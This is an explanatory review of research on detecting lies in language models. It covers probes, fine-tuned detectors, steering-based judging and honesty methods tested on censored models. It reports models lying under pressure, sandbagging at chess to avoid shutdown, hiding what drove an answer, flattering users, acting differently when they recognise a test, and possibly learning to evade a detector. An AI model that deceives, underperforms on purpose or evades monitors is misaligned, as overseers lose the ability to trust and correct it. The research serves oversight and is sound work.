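In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, applied linear probes to strategic deception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues used scenarios from this and earlier work, including insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Prompts encouraged the model to lie for some goal, and the model then wrote its own answers. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements worked in some of these scenarios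 but not others. Ying and colleagues' own probes missed sycophantic lies, as did the probes they tested from earlier work.

EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest, describes five linear probes that worked fairly well within single scenarios. On unfamiliar data, each probe gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A judge model that read the conversation had the advantage of context and could use its own knowledge to estimate the suspect model's knowledge.

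Some of the models used in these tests may not have been lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that a test of lie detection needs a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. Researchers often train models to behave dishonestly and then check only the behavior. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might represent the sky as green, or it might produce the sentence automatically, so a detector might be correct not to flag the claim as a lie.

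A post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, says the researchers surveyed seven families of such models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This makes detectors' earlier successes as hard to interpret as their failures, since a detector could score well by recognizing the effects of the special training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models and used the reasoning that the models write before answering to verify their hidden beliefs.

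### A more flexible detector has the same problem

Detectors might have trouble with unfamiliar lies because they use linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried a much more flexible detector, which could use everything the model computes. They fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

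They first needed examples of lies that models had told without special training. They asked each question neutrally, recorded the model's answer, then asked again under pressure. In one setting, a model learned that it would be shut down and deleted if its chess rating rose above 1,200, and it gave a wrong move. In another, the prompt marked a wrong option with a star, and the model chose that option and justified it without mentioning the star. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers and changed about a quarter of the labels.

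The researchers trained the detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. Liu and colleagues had found that variety improved probes for true and false answers, but varied lies may be harder to learn from because they have less in common.

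Detectors seemed to transfer between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models denying that they could make pictures from text characters worked well on models deliberately playing chess badly, since both involve a false claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of these failures come from the labels. The model that followed the star might have no access to the cause of its choice, in which case its explanation was wrong but not a lie. A model playing a company spokesperson might represent the company's false story as true while in that role. A detector trained on such cases could learn to spot role-play instead of lying.

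Asking a large model worked much better. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with a prompt, and models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves. These scores may overstate how well this would work in practice, because some transcripts contained an explicit instruction to lie, which any reader could notice, and the labels came from a large language model reading the evidence.

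Even a high AUROC may not be enough for monitoring, because lies are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in a balanced test set. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 lies and 999 honest answers, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be a lie.

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research organization FAR.AI considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard. It also discusses using detectors during development to help make a model honest. For that, a detector would have to keep working throughout training, since a model rewarded for passing the detector's test might learn to evade it instead of telling the truth. FAR.AI says "the research is not there yet".

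### Steered answers as a reference for judges

Steering can also be used to evaluate a model without changing the answers its users receive. Developers often ask one language model to judge another's responses, but a judge may overlook subtle manipulation if it has nothing to compare a response with. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, used steering to supply a comparison. They call their method JUSSA:

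1. They took one question and wrote two prompts for it, a neutral one and one that encouraged manipulation, and recorded the model's answer to the neutral prompt.
2. They used an optimization procedure to find a vector that made the model more likely to give this answer even after the manipulative prompt.
3. For each new response they wanted to check, they added the vector at layer 10 of the model, Gemma-2-2B, and had it answer again.
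4. They showed the judge both answers and used only its score for the original one.

JUSSA takes the general idea of steering towards honesty from work such as ITI, but it needs only one example and does not average activations or select heads.

The researchers tested it on kinds of manipulation such as implying false expertise or inventing a shortage to create urgency. Across nine categories, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.946 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and from 0.859 to 0.929 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A second test used feedback on poems, where the manipulative prompt added that the user really liked the poem. The results for the smallest and largest versions of GPT-4.1, pooling the manipulation categories, were:

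| Judge | Manipulation, one answer | Manipulation, JUSSA | Flattery, one answer | Flattery, JUSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering is better suited to evaluation than to deployment, because a deployed method has to work on every input, while a failed steering attempt during an audit leaves the original assessment intact. The results in the table contradict the second claim, since the extra answer made two of the four worse. The extra answer seems to help a judge that is capable enough to use the comparison but has not already mastered the task.

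They also found that nearly all of the improvement came from pairs of responses that the judge had ranked wrongly on its own. Some improvement on those pairs would happen with any second attempt, since a judge that made random errors would do better on pairs it had got wrong and worse on pairs it had got right. GPT-4.1 nano shows that pattern on manipulation, but GPT-4.1 improved on both groups. Its AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.815 on the pairs it had misranked and from 0.930 to 0.945 on the rest.

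Human ratings support the claim that the vector reduced manipulation. In the nine categories, people rated the original manipulative response worse than the steered one 89% of the time. Annotators often disagreed about how to rank the responses, so the ratings are more reliable as an average than for any single case.

### What the authors did next

Kenneth Li finished a PhD at Harvard in May 2025. In the dissertation, *Mechanistic Control of Language Models* (Li, 2025), Li argues that even a partial understanding of a model's inner workings can give useful ways to control it. That year, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also published *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with Yida Chen. They studied the effects of including some toxic text in pretraining and applied ITI to toxicity instead of truthfulness. Li also worked with Vignav Ramesh on having language models communicate by passing each other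 activations instead of text.

Marks moved to Anthropic and now leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile from the AI safety research program MATS, the team aims to oversee AI systems by checking for anything suspicious in the processes behind their behavior. One problem it works on is detecting when a model is lying even if the conversation gives little sign of it. The team studies internal activations and also works on better ways to question models. Marks's posts from October and November 2025 cover both approaches. One describes steering models that recognize they are being tested so that they act as they would in real use.

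In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for making models honest and detecting their lies, tested on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Simple methods did best. DAIR.AI's summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, and that asking a model separately whether its own statements were lies gave an AUROC of 0.82–0.88.

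The objection that Cooney and colleagues raise about artificial liars applied to those models. In March 2026, Marks and others addressed it by testing models that already gave false answers for another reason. Casademunt and colleagues studied models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to discuss, or make false claims about, topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the relevant information.

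The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside ten of these for tuning. They used GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions more freely, to compile over 1,500 facts for scoring the remaining 90. They trained probes with logistic regression on unrelated true and false material, but steered along the difference in means from the same data. The 2023 results had suggested this use of one vector for classifying and another for steering.

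Three methods produced truthful answers more reliably than steering did. The first was fine-tuning the model on honest answers about other subjects. The second was putting 16 correct answers that the model itself had given to TruthfulQA questions in the prompt as examples. The third was having the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. The researchers wrote a document that contrasted the answers of a censored "Chinese AI" with those of an "Unbiased AI", and the model often filled in the second part truthfully. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, although none of them eliminated false answers.

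The probes did better than the steering. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored model to classify its own responses, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model, and linear probes reached similar accuracy with less computation. The probes' training data included no examples about censored topics, so the result supports the idea that a direction learned from ordinary statements can help catch falsehoods that were not planted for an experiment.
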